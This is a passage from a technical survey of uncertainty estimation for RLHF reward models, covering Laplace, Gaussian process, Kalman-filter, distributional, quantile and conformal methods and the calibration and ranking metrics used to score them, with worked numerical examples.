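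The Hessian is much harder to handle here. A linear head on a 1,024-number embedding has a Hessian of about a million entries, which a computer can invert easily. The Hessian for the 65,536 numbers in one rank-16 adapter for a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix would have 4.3 billion entries, and a model has many adapted matrices. Practical versions therefore approximate the Hessian, which adds a second approximation to the method.

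Yang and colleagues also combine the method with an ensemble. Each member i has its own reward and Laplace variance Λᵢ. They assume that the K members' errors are independent, so they take the variance of the average reward to be ΣΛᵢ/K². With five members that each have a variance of 0.04, this gives 0.008, however much the five rewards differ. The formula therefore leaves out the disagreement that an ensemble is meant to measure. Treating the members as equally plausible models would give the average Laplace variance plus the variance of their rewards, a total of at least 0.04 in this example.

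The experiments used a reward model with 70 million parameters. They tested its uncertainty estimates with best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The rewards of uncertain answers were lowered before the reward model picked.

A different Bayesian design updates the model's distribution over rewards while the model is in use. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats the reward as a hidden random variable and infers its posterior from a few example preferences supplied with the input. The posterior reflects uncertainty about what the particular user wants as well as about the answer.

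### A Gaussian process head for pairs

In the linear head, u grows in proportion to the length of the embedding and depends on which directions the data cover, not on how close the nearest training example is. A Gaussian process instead gives similar outputs to nearby inputs and becomes more uncertain with distance from the training data. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds a Gaussian process head to a pairwise reward model, which reads a prompt and two answers together and estimates their reward gap.

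The head computes a long vector of random features, φ(h), from the backbone's last hidden state h. Each feature is the cosine of a fixed random combination of the entries of h. The product φ(h)ᵀφ(h′) is large when h and h′ are close and falls towards zero as they move apart, so a linear layer on these features behaves approximately like a Gaussian process. This layer is trained together with the backbone. Spectral normalisation, which caps how much a layer can stretch its input, helps to keep different texts from being mapped to the same hidden state. Without such a constraint, distance between hidden states would be a poor measure of how unfamiliar a text is.

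After training, one more pass over the data gives the covariance Σ, whose inverse is

Σ⁻¹ = τI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ

This is the linear head's Hessian, but it uses random features instead of embedding differences and includes the weights that *RewardUQ* leaves out. The model then calculates u = √(1 + κ φᵀΣφ), where κ is a scaling factor, and divides its estimate of the reward gap by u. A gap of 2 gives a preference probability of 0.88 when u is 1 and 0.73 when u is 2. Dividing by a positive number never changes which answer ranks higher, so this step can improve calibration but not the win rate. Xu and colleagues report that average uncertainty is higher on two benchmarks that differ from the training data than on data similar to it. They send the most uncertain pairs to a stronger language model to judge.

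They chose a pairwise model, arguing that the arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards makes it hard to put a prior on a model that scores answers one at a time. That is a good reason to distrust the uncertainty of a single reward, but answers can still be scored separately, because the linear head's formula gives a well-defined uncertainty for the difference between two embeddings. Separate scoring also takes less computation, since eight answers to a prompt need only eight scores but form 28 pairs.

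### Updating the posterior one label at a time

Active learning needs a new posterior after every label or batch of labels, which led Das and colleagues to drop the Hessian's weights. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) updates the posterior with an extended Kalman filter, a method from robotics and signal processing that maintains a Gaussian distribution over a hidden state and corrects it with each noisy measurement. Here, the hidden state is the reward model's weights and each measurement is a preference label.

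The covariance of a Gaussian over all the weights would be far too large, so the filter works with 200 coordinates:

1. Train the network briefly on a small labelled set, recording its weights along the way.
2. Find the main directions in which the weights moved, using singular value decomposition, and store them as the columns of a matrix M.
3. Write the full weights as θ = θ₀ + Mv, where θ₀ is the end point of the brief training and v has 200 entries. Start with a Gaussian belief about v.
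4. When a label arrives, linearise the predicted preference probability around the current mean of v. Move the mean in proportion to the difference between the label and the prediction, and reduce the covariance.

The program measures uncertainty by drawing samples of v, converting each into a complete reward model and comparing the models' predictions. It never has to retrain on old labels.

The filter's update is close to the Laplace approximation, as a one-dimensional case shows. Suppose a weight has variance 0.25, the inverse of the 4 in the earlier example, and the next label comes from a toss-up pair (p = 0.5) that differs by one unit in that feature. If the filter takes the label's noise variance to be p(1 − p), the pair raises the inverse variance from 4 to 4.25, the same 1/4 it would add to the weighted Hessian. The filter calculates this contribution only once, when the label arrives,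 so it can update quickly without giving every pair the same weight. Zhou and Biyik, however, fix the noise variance in advance.

The model can't represent uncertainty in any direction outside the chosen subspace. Gradient descent moves the weights in directions that the training pairs inform, so M may lack the directions that no pair informs, where epistemic uncertainty should be greatest. Random directions avoid this bias, and Zhou and Biyik found that they matched or beat learned directions once the subspace was large enough.

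The main experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units on simulated control tasks, where the method was at least as well calibrated as four Bayesian baselines, measured by expected calibration error. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the method will work for reward models built on large language models. For a model with a billion weights, M alone would hold 200 billion numbers. It would hold about 30 million for one of *RewardUQ*'s small heads on a frozen backbone, which is manageable. The single Gaussian also suits one annotator better than a crowd with conflicting tastes, and none of the methods they tried predicted crowd-sourced labels well.

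### Predicting a mean and a spread

Lou and colleagues call their distributional model URM. For each attribute of an answer, such as helpfulness or coherence, its head outputs a mean μ and the logarithm of a standard deviation s. The logarithm keeps s positive. The model learns from HelpSteer 2, a dataset with numerical ratings of each attribute, by maximising the likelihood of the ratings. For a rating R, the loss is, up to a constant,

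log s + (R − μ)² / (2s²)

Increasing s raises the first term for every answer but lowers the second term whenever the prediction misses. The total is lowest when s² equals the average squared miss. If answers of a certain kind get ratings of 2 and 4 equally often, the best fit is μ = 3 and s = 1. A million more ratings with the same split would leave s at 1, so the predicted spread is mainly aleatoric. It can also include errors from a model that is too small or trained too briefly, since those errors also raise the average squared miss.

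The loss does not constrain the spread s for answers unlike any in the training data, so the network extrapolates. Lou and colleagues found a larger spread on arithmetic, which they used as a stand-in for unfamiliar input. This result is encouraging, but the loss does not guarantee that the spread will be larger on other unfamiliar inputs.

Lou and colleagues also tried training with squared error, comparing a random reward drawn from the predicted Gaussian with the rating. The expected loss is (R − μ)² + s², which is lowest at s = 0, so training pushes the spread towards zero regardless of the ratings. The random draws did help the model rank answers. On RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 answer pairs, the squared-error version scored 92.9% from one starting model and 89.9% from another. The likelihood version scored 91.7% and 87.6%, slightly below an otherwise identical head with no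 spread (92.0% and 88.3%). They used the likelihood version for their other uncertainty experiments because its spread is more informative.

URM computes an answer's reward as a weighted sum of its attribute scores, but its uncertainty as the unweighted sum of the variances of those scores. An attribute with a weight near zero can therefore make an answer look uncertain while barely affecting its reward. If the attributes are independent, the variance of the reward is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by the square of the attribute's weight.

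To estimate epistemic uncertainty, Lou and colleagues train three URMs with different random seeds, head initialisations and batches, and take the largest gap between their rewards. Rewards of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.9 give an uncertainty of 0.9. Unlike a standard deviation, the largest gap tends to grow with the size of the ensemble. For normally distributed rewards, it averages 1.7 standard deviations with three members and 3.1 with ten, so a cut-off chosen for one ensemble size doesn't suit another.

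### Learning the spread from pairs

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (PURM) also predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each answer, but it learns them from preference labels alone. The probability that A beats B is the average of σ(x), where x is a random reward gap with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance s_A² + s_B². This average has no simple formula, so PURM estimates it from random draws of x. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to make the observed labels more likely.

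A larger spread pulls the predicted probability towards one half. Since training makes the observed labels more likely, it shrinks the spread when the label agrees with the model's ranking of a pair and widens it when they disagree. The spread therefore depends on how often labels contradict the ranking, which is again mostly label noise. As with other models of noisy rewards, the labels alone can't distinguish a wide spread from a small gap between the means.

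PURM estimates an answer's uncertainty by averaging how much its reward distribution overlaps with those of many other answers, rather than by reporting the standard deviation. It measures overlap with the Bhattacharyya coefficient. For two Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1, this coefficient is 1 when the means are equal, 0.61 when they are 2 apart and 0.14 when they are 4 apart.

This measure depends heavily on how an answer's mean reward compares with those of the other answers. Suppose the other answers have mean rewards of −2, 0 and 2, and every standard deviation is 1. An answer with a mean reward of 0 has an average overlap of 0.74, while one with a mean reward of 4 has 0.25. The second answer counts as far more certain, although the model predicts the same spread for both and none of the other answers scores as high. In reinforcement learning, a penalty based on overlap would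 therefore penalize ordinary answers more than outliers, which are the most likely to exploit an error in the reward model. PURM compares each new answer with a window of recent ones, so high-scoring answers lose this advantage once high scores become common. The recent answers also belong to other prompts, where the zero point of the reward may differ.

In the paper's test with flipped labels, PURM's uncertainty rose until half the labels were flipped and then fell, as it should. But contradictory labels also shrink the gaps between mean rewards, which increases the overlap even if the standard deviations stay the same. The test therefore supports the overlap measure but doesn't show that the predicted standard deviations contribute to it.

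### Quantiles

A Gaussian describes some disagreements poorly. If half the raters give an answer 1 and half give it 5, the best-fitting Gaussian is centred on 3, a rating nobody gave. Quantile regression makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The model outputs several numbers per answer, such as the rewards that 10% and 50% of ratings should fall below.

Training uses the pinball loss. For the 90% quantile, the loss is 0.9 per unit when the prediction is below the rating and 0.1 per unit when it is above. Raising the prediction slightly reduces the loss by 0.9 per unit for every rating above it and increases the loss by 0.1 per unit for every rating below it. These effects cancel when 10% of the ratings are above the prediction and 90% are below, which makes the prediction the 90% quantile.

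The distance between the outer quantiles, like URM's standard deviation, measures the scatter of the ratings, not the model's epistemic uncertainty. The predicted quantiles can also be wrong, and conformal methods correct such errors. For example, an overfitted model may place its 5% and 95% quantiles so close together that only 75% of new ratings fall between them, instead of 90%.

### Conformal intervals step by step

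Conformal prediction can start from any of the uncertainty estimates above. Suppose a reward model gives each answer a reward r and an uncertainty u, and we want intervals that contain the true rating 90% of the time.

1. Set aside a calibration set that the model hasn't trained on, say 99 answers with known ratings.
2. Calculate a conformity score for each, which measures how badly the model missed. A simple choice is |rating − r| / u.
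3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, with n calibration answers and a tolerated error rate α, it is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new answer, include every rating whose score would not exceed the threshold. If the threshold is 1.8, the interval runs from r − 1.8u to r + 1.8u.

With this score, the conformal procedure sets β from data. If the uncertainties are half as large as they should be, the scores and the threshold both double.

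The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the 99 calibration answers and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. The new answer's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds however poor the reward model is, but a poor model produces wide intervals.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds its score from quantiles. The model divides the range of rewards for each answer into intervals of equal predicted probability. For any given number of neighbouring intervals, the method takes the shortest block of that many. An answer's score is the smallest number whose block contains its true rating. If the threshold is nine, a new answer gets its shortest block of nine intervals. This block is wider when the answer's predicted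 quantiles are more spread out, and it can be asymmetric when the ratings are.

Pan and colleagues' proof of coverage also assumes that the shortest block of eight intervals always lies inside the shortest block of nine, and likewise for other sizes. They justify this by assuming that the distribution of rewards has one peak. They list that assumption only for their stronger result on coverage for individual answers, but the proof of the basic guarantee uses it too. An answer that splits raters into two camps can violate the one-peak assumption.

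### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% coverage is an average over answers like those in the calibration set. If nine answers in ten are everyday chat and one in ten is mathematics, the intervals could cover 95% of the chat ratings and only 45% of the mathematics ratings and still reach 90% overall. Pan and colleagues prove that their intervals approach the right coverage for almost every kind of answer as the calibration set grows, but only if the learned quantiles approach the true ones. This stronger guarantee therefore lacks an advantage of the basic one, which holds even if the model is wrong.

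The guarantee also lapses when the language model's answers stop resembling the calibration set, which soon happens during reinforcement learning. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe shift of this kind may make their intervals less reliable. Selection can also break the guarantee, even when all the answers come from the original distribution. If a language model writes ten answers and only the one with the highest reward score is kept, that score is more likely than average to be too high, so its interval may miss the true rating more than 10% of the time. Restoring the guarantee would take new ratings of answers that the current language model produces and the current procedure selects.

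### When nobody observes the reward

Step 2 of the procedure compares the prediction with a true value. Pan and colleagues use numerical ratings from three datasets, so their intervals cover ratings. Most preference data record only which of two answers won, so a conformal method can directly predict only the winner. For each pair, it predicts a set containing only A, only B, or both. These sets are often uninformative because they contain both answers. For example, if annotators split 75 to 25 on every pair, a method that must include the actual winner 90% of the time has to include both answers for at least 60% of pairs.

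*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) converts these sets into statements about the hidden reward gap. The method first trains a language model by DPO on part of the labelled pairs. On the remaining pairs, it uses the model's implicit rewards to calculate conformity scores and choose a threshold, so that the predicted set misses the actual winner at most a fraction δ of the time. It then takes an error rate α larger than δ and keeps every reward gap under which the winner would fall in the set with probability at least 1 − δ/α.

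Suppose α is 0.30, δ is 0.10 and the set contains only A. The method keeps the gaps that give A at least a two-thirds chance of winning, which are those of 0.69 or more. The true gap lies outside this range only if the set misses the winner more than a third of the time for pairs like this one. Since the set misses the winner at most 10% of the time overall, this can happen for at most 30% of pairs, so the range contains the true gap at least 70% of the time.

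The result is much weaker than an ordinary interval because it has a lower end but no upper end, and it excludes nothing if the predicted set contains both answers. The lower end depends on the settings. Liu and colleagues set α to 0.30 and δ to 0.20 in their main language-model experiments, which use rankings of six answers. For a pair, the same values would put the lower end at −0.69, so B could still be better.

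Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, the conversion relies on the Bradley-Terry model. If the true preference probabilities differ from the model's by 0.05 on average, the bound on the error rate in this example rises from 30% to 45%. Liu and colleagues use the range of gaps to train a language model cautiously, by optimising for the worst gap in the range. When the set contains only A, the training objective is highest at a preference probability of two thirds, even if annotators choose A 90% of the time. Adding unlabelled pairs doesn't change that target, and Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting bias can persist however many are added.

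## How are accuracy and calibration scored when a model reports an interval?

A typical test set for reward models records only which answer in each pair people preferred, so evaluators can't directly check whether a reward interval covers the true reward. They instead check what the intervals imply about each pair. Accuracy measures count how often the model ranks the preferred answer higher and how often the intervals leave that ranking uncertain. Calibration measures compare the predicted preference probabilities, and their bounds, with how often people chose each answer.

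### Four outcomes and a ranking score

The win rate is the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward. It takes no account of the intervals, so *RewardUQ* also divides the pairs by whether the two intervals overlap. Suppose a model produces these counts on 1,000 pairs:

| | Confident (no overlap) | Unconfident (overlap) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (preferred answer ranks higher) | 450 | 450 | 900 |
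| False (preferred answer ranks lower or ties) | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The win rate is 90%. The confident true rate is 45% and the confident false rate is 1%, both as shares of all 1,000 pairs. Only 10 of the 460 confident predictions are wrong, or 2.2%, compared with 10% of all predictions, so the intervals help identify which predictions are more likely to be wrong.

Widening the intervals lowers both the confident true rate, which should be high, and the confident false rate, which should be low. *RewardUQ* combines the two into one ranking score:

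ranking score = (confident true rate) / (w + α(1 − w)) − (confident false rate) / ((1 − w) + αw)

Here w is the win rate, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that is unrelated to the error rate in conformal prediction.

With α = 0, the score is the share of correct rankings that are confident minus the share of wrong rankings that are confident. In the example, this is 450/900 − 10/100 = 0.40. A model that is confident on the same share of its correct and wrong rankings scores zero, however accurate it is. With α = 1, both denominators equal 1, so the score is the confident true rate minus the confident false rate, here 0.44. If the intervals have no width, this score is 2w − 1, which depends only on the win rate w. *RewardUQ* uses α = 0.2 as a compromise between confidence and accuracy, which gives the example model 0.45.

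### Models that tie

Once the size of the test set is fixed, three of the four counts can still vary. The score reduces them to one number, so very different models can tie. *RewardUQ* illustrates this with sets of counts for 110 test pairs, shown here with the win rate and the score at all three values of α:

| Model | Confident true | Unconfident true | Confident false | Unconfident false | Win rate | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
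|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 2 | 8 | 91% | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| B | 42 | 63 | 1 | 4 | 95% | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| C | 70 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 91% | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| D | 40 | 8 | 2 | 60 | 44% | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| E | 48 | 52 | 10 | 0 | 91% | −0.52 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

Models A, B and C tie at α = 0, although B makes half as many errors as A, and C is confident far more often than either. Models A, D and E tie at α = 1, although D ranks most pairs incorrectly and E is confident about all its errors.

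Setting α to 0.2 breaks these ties, but it ranks D first in the table despite a win rate below chance. D and A differ only in their unconfident predictions. Correcting 52 of D's unconfident errors gives A's results, yet the score falls from 0.63 to 0.33. Such corrections lower the score at any α below 1, provided the model has some confident predictions, because they reduce the share of correct rankings that are confident and increase the share of errors that are confident. In the 1,000-pair example, correcting 50 of the 90 unconfident errors would raise the win rate from 90% to 95% and lower the score from 0.45 to 0.43. A ranking score is therefore hard to interpret without the win rate beside it.

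Models with different confidence patterns can also tie at α = 0.2. For example, two models that each rank 90 pairs correctly and 10 wrongly both score 0.54 if one is confident in 50 of its correct rankings and none of its errors, and the other is confident in 73 correct rankings and 7 errors.

### When zero-width intervals score higher

A model whose intervals have no width is confident about every pair that isn't an exact tie. With a win rate of 90% and α = 0.2, it scores

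0.90/0.92 − 0.10/0.28 = 0.98 − 0.36 = 0.62

The model in the 1,000-pair example has the same win rate, with confidence on half its correct rankings and a tenth of its wrong ones. It scores

0.45/0.92 − 0.01/0.28 = 0.49 − 0.04 = 0.45

The model with zero-width intervals wins, although only the other model's intervals carry any information.

This happens because, at this win rate, the denominators make one confident error cancel 0.92/0.28 = 3.3 confident correct rankings. Shrinking the example model's intervals to zero width would add 450 confident correct rankings and 90 confident errors. That is five correct rankings for each error, more than the 3.3 needed, so its score would also rise to 0.62. The result therefore depends partly on the interval multiplier β, as well as on α and the win rate. With α below about 0.09, the example model would score higher than the zero-width one. It would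 also score higher at α = 0.2 if both models had a win rate of 70%, by 0.39 to 0.24.

Preferring the zero-width model is defensible for some uses. Suppose a developer uses the reward model to label new pairs automatically and keeps only the confident labels. The zero-width model gives 900 correct labels and 100 wrong ones, while the example model gives 450 and 10. The larger set is more useful if a wrong label does less than five times as much harm as a correct label does good. The example model is better if wrong labels do more harm than that, or if the developer wants to know which pairs to send to a human annotator, because zero-width intervals don't show which predictions are uncertain.

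### Expected calibration error

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), evaluators sort the predicted preference probabilities into bins. In each bin they take the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |observed frequency − average prediction|

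Suppose 400 of 2,000 predictions fall between 0.7 and 0.8 and average 0.76, and the answer in question won 272 of those 400 comparisons. The observed frequency is 0.68, which is 0.08 below the average prediction. The bin holds a fifth of the predictions, so it adds 0.016 to the ECE.

Preference datasets usually store each pair with the preferred answer first, so an evaluator who records only the predicted probability that the first answer wins will find that it wins 100% of the time in every bin. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, therefore enter each pair twice, once in each order, with opposite labels.

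If a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.75 in each of 100 pairs, and that answer wins 75 times, the model is perfectly calibrated. When the preferred answer is always listed first, there are 75 predictions of 0.75 and 25 of 0.25, all labelled as wins. These predictions differ from the observed frequency of 100% by 0.25 and 0.75, so the ECE is 0.375. Including the flipped pairs adds 25 predictions of 0.75 and 75 of 0.25, all labelled as losses. The observed frequencies are then 75% and 25%, which match the predictions, so the ECE is zero.

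Shen and colleagues describe this as equivalent to an earlier method that records only the higher of the two probabilities for each pair. That holds if one half is the edge of a bin. With an odd number of equal-width bins, the middle bin contains both copies of every near-tie. Its average prediction and observed frequency are both exactly one half, whatever the annotators chose, so it never adds to the ECE. This can make a model whose predictions cluster around one half look better calibrated than it is. The flipped copies add no new evidence, so 1,000 pairs still provide only 1,000 observations.

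The choice of bins can make the measured calibration error too low or too high. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that opposite errors within a bin can cancel. If half the predictions in a bin are 0.1 too high and half are 0.1 too low, the measured gap is zero. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) shows that binning can only lower the apparent error with unlimited data, but that using many bins on a limited test set leaves few examples in each bin and adds noise.

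Because the ECE uses absolute gaps, this noise doesn't average out to zero. A perfectly calibrated model tested on 1,000 pairs, spread evenly over ten bins, would have an ECE of about 0.02 by chance. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that the ECE of an unchanged model falls as the test set grows, so scores from test sets of different sizes are hard to compare. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) states that bins with equal numbers of predictions have lower bias than bins of equal width.

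### Calibration of the bounds

*RewardUQ* extends this idea to the probability bounds. It bins the lower bounds and counts an error only in bins where the average lower bound is above the observed frequency. For example, a bin with an average lower bound of 0.60 has an error of 0.05 if the observed frequency is 0.55, and no error if the frequency is 0.70. For upper bounds, a bin has an error only when the observed frequency is above the average upper bound.

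Each pair appears in both orders, and the lower bound on the probability that A beats B is one minus the upper bound on the probability that B beats A. A violation of the lower bound in one order is therefore a violation of the upper bound in the other, so the lower-bound and upper-bound errors are equal. *RewardUQ* reports them as a single number, the expected bound calibration error (EBCE).

The EBCE doesn't penalise wide intervals. Infinitely wide reward intervals give probability bounds of 0 and 1, which no frequency can fall outside, so they have a perfect EBCE of 0.

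At the other extreme, intervals with no width have an EBCE of exactly half the ECE. In the worked bin, the lower bound equals the prediction of 0.76 and exceeds the observed frequency of 0.68 by 0.08, which adds to both scores. In the mirror-image bin, the prediction is 0.24 and the frequency is 0.32, so the lower bound is below the frequency and the gap adds only to the ECE. A model with no uncertainty estimate can therefore reach a low EBCE just by making well-calibrated point predictions.

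For each method, *RewardUQ* picks the settings with the highest ranking score among those with an ECE of at most 0.05 and an EBCE of at most 0.01. This rules out infinitely wide intervals, since a model that is never confident has a ranking score of 0. Zero-width intervals can still pass if the ECE is at most 0.02.

A low EBCE also doesn't mean that the bounds hold for individual pairs. Suppose a bin contains pairs with a lower bound of 0.60, and the true preference probability is 0.40 for half of them and 0.90 for the rest. The observed frequency will be about 0.65, so the bin has no error, but the lower bound is wrong for half the pairs.

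### Scores that also reward informative predictions

A model that gives every pair a probability of one half is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless because it never ranks one answer above the other. When each pair is entered in both orders, the observed frequency is exactly one half, so the ECE is zero on any test set.

Calibration can improve while a model's accuracy falls. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels in the UltraFeedback dataset, the reward models kept 93% to 95% of their peak accuracy on held-out pairs, and the ECE fell from 0.183 to 0.086. Random flips pull a model's learned probabilities towards one half. An answer that annotators would choose 95% of the time wins only 68% of the time in the flipped data (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05). This shift usually leaves the ranking intact and offsets some of the original model's overconfidence.

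*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured the ECE of existing reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a reward model picks the best of four answers. Better-calibrated models were usually more accurate, but the link was weaker for mathematics and for instructions with precise constraints.

The Brier score and the log loss measure calibration and informativeness together. For each pair, let p be the probability the model gave to the answer people preferred. The Brier score averages (1 − p)² over the pairs, and the log loss averages −log p. Lower is better for both. Neither score requires bins, and neither changes if the evaluator swaps the two answers in a pair.

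| Probability given to the favourite | Favourite wins | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no real favourite) | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 90% | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

The ECE ranks the uninformative model equal to the one that correctly predicts 0.90, and ahead of the two models that are right 90% of the time but miscalibrated. The Brier score and the log loss both rank the uninformative model last. They disagree about the two miscalibrated models because the log loss penalizes confident errors more heavily. If a model gives the favourite a probability of 0.99 and the favourite loses, the Brier score for that pair is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, while the log loss is 4.6 and has no maximum.

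For a group of predictions that all equal p, with observed frequency f, the Brier score splits into two parts:

Brier score = (p − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first part is the squared calibration gap. The second part is smallest when the model sorts the comparisons into groups with nearly certain outcomes. For the model that predicts 0.70, the first part is 0.04 and the second is 0.09.

The Brier score and the log loss are strictly proper, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting their actual belief. But they score only a single probability, not the interval around it. A joint log loss, which scores predictions for several pairs at once, can test epistemic uncertainty more directly.

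Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove that no scoring rule that depends only on the reported range and the outcome is strictly proper for a forecaster whose belief is a range of probabilities. For example, a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is between 0.6 and 0.8 may find that one report has the best expected score if the chance is 0.6 and another if it is 0.8, and the forecaster's belief doesn't determine how much weight to give each case.

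Their solution scores the forecaster by how well a decision based on the forecast turns out. The person using the forecast makes that decision with a rule for handling a range, such as averaging over it or preparing for the worst case. For the score to be strictly proper, the user must draw this rule at random from a distribution that the forecaster knows.

Therefore, no fixed formula can reward honest intervals for every purpose. Choosing α in the ranking score is a judgement about how the intervals will be used, because α sets how many confident correct rankings one confident error cancels.

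### Does the uncertainty rank the errors?

The ranking score and the EBCE depend on the interval multiplier β. Other measures use only the order of the pairs from most to least certain, so multiplying every uncertainty by ten doesn't affect them.

The most common score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct prediction. Suppose three correct rankings have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two wrong ones have 0.3 and 0.5. The wrong ranking has the higher uncertainty in five of the six wrong-correct pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random uncertainties would give 0.5 on average.

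The methods give an uncertainty value for each answer, but scoring a reward model requires one for each pair of answers. The overlap rule suggests a natural way to combine the two values. Two intervals are separate when the gap between the rewards is larger than β times the sum of the uncertainties. Dividing the gap by that sum gives the value of β at which the intervals first touch, and a higher value means a more certain ranking.

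This choice also connects the AUROC to the ranking score. As β rises from zero, fewer rankings remain confident. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the confident share of correct rankings against the confident share of wrong ones at each β. The ranking score at α = 0 is the height of one point on this curve above the diagonal, so it uses a single β, while the AUROC uses all of them.

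A small reward gap is itself a sign that a ranking may be wrong. If every answer had the same uncertainty, the ratio would order the pairs by the gap alone and could still give a high AUROC. Evaluators should therefore compare an uncertainty estimate with the plain reward gap, which any reward model provides without extra computation.

Accuracy on the more certain half of the pairs is easier to interpret. The evaluator discards the less certain half and recalculates accuracy on the rest. If accuracy rises from 90% to 98%, it must be 82% on the discarded half. The area under the accuracy–rejection curve averages accuracy on the retained pairs over all possible cut-offs.

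An evaluator can also fix the accuracy and count how many pairs the model can keep at that level. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists this measure as coverage at a given accuracy. *SCOPE* (2026) takes a similar approach for language models that judge pairs of answers. The user chooses the highest acceptable error rate among accepted judgements, and a conformal procedure finds the loosest uncertainty threshold that stays within that limit. In the 1,000-pair example, a user who tolerates a 5% error rate could accept all 460 confident rankings.

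The Spearman rank correlation between uncertainty and error is harder to compare across models because its maximum depends on the win rate. Even if every error is more uncertain than every correct ranking, the correlation reaches only 0.52 at a win rate of 90% and 0.79 at 70%. Similarly, accuracy on the most certain half can rise at most 10 points above a win rate of 90%, but up to 30 points above a win rate of 70%.

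*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) recommends the prediction–rejection ratio for separating the quality of uncertainty estimates from the accuracy of predictions. This ratio divides the improvement from rejecting uncertain cases by the improvement from rejecting cases in a perfect order. Developers choosing a model to deploy also need to know its accuracy, since a model can rank its errors well and still make too many.

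All these measures weight every error equally. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same pattern of errors, and so the same score, even if one makes its serious errors with more confidence. For a reward model, ranking a dangerous answer above a safe one would count the same as misranking two harmless answers that differ only in style.

### What is the true probability when each pair has one label?

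Calibration compares predictions with a true preference probability, which has to be defined. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) defines it as the preference of the whole population and treats a label as the choice of one person drawn at random. Under this definition, a pair can have a probability of 0.7 even if every person is completely sure of their choice.

A single label can't show whether the true probability for a pair is 0.7. Suppose a model gives its favourite a probability of 0.7 on 100 pairs, and the favourite wins 70 of them. Two very different situations fit these results:

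| | People split 70 to 30 on every pair | Everyone agrees on every pair |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Best Brier score any model could get | 0.21 | 0 |
| Narrow interval around 0.7 | Correct for every pair | Wrong for every pair |
| Chance that two annotators agree | 58% | 100% |

The model's epistemic uncertainty should be small if people are split on every pair, because it has nothing left to learn, and large if they are unanimous, because it is missing information that would identify the 30 pairs it has wrong. With one label per pair, the ECE and the Brier score are the same in both cases. A second independent label for each pair would distinguish the two cases, because annotators would agree far more often in the unanimous one.

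Extra labels also make squared-error scores easier to interpret. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) compares predictions with the share of annotators who chose each answer. It proves that having only n annotators per pair raises the expected squared error by an amount that is the same for every model. For a pair with true probability p, this amount is p(1 − p)/n. If p = 0.7, it is 0.21 with one annotator, 0.05 with four and 0.02 with ten. This doesn't change which model is expected to score best, but it hides how close each one is to perfect. With at least two labels per pair, evaluators can estimate the added error from how much the annotators disagree, and subtract it.

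A few annotators are not enough to check the interval for a single pair. If the true probability that an annotator prefers one response is 0.7, the observed share of four annotators who prefer it has a standard error of 0.23. Reducing this to 0.05 would take about 84 annotators. Evaluators who cannot afford that many can only check averages over many pairs.

Reducing several votes to one majority label also changes the probability that a model should predict. If 70% of people prefer an answer, it wins a majority among three random annotators 78% of the time. A model that correctly predicts individual choices will therefore look underconfident when scored on majority labels. Careless annotation has the opposite effect. If a fifth of labels are coin flips, an answer that 90% of people prefer will win only 82% of the time, and a model that predicts 0.90 will look overconfident.

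Datasets with several labels per pair can reveal differences that the win rate misses. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers tested whether reward models could identify the pairs on which annotators diverged significantly. For standard models, they used a small reward gap as the sign of disagreement.

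On MultiPref, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels had an AUROC of 0.46 for this task, slightly worse than guessing, so a probability near one half from a standard reward model is poor evidence that people would disagree. A model trained on all the annotators' labels to predict a mean and a variance for each answer reached 0.62. The two models were almost equally accurate at predicting which answer annotators preferred (66.3% and 66.4%).

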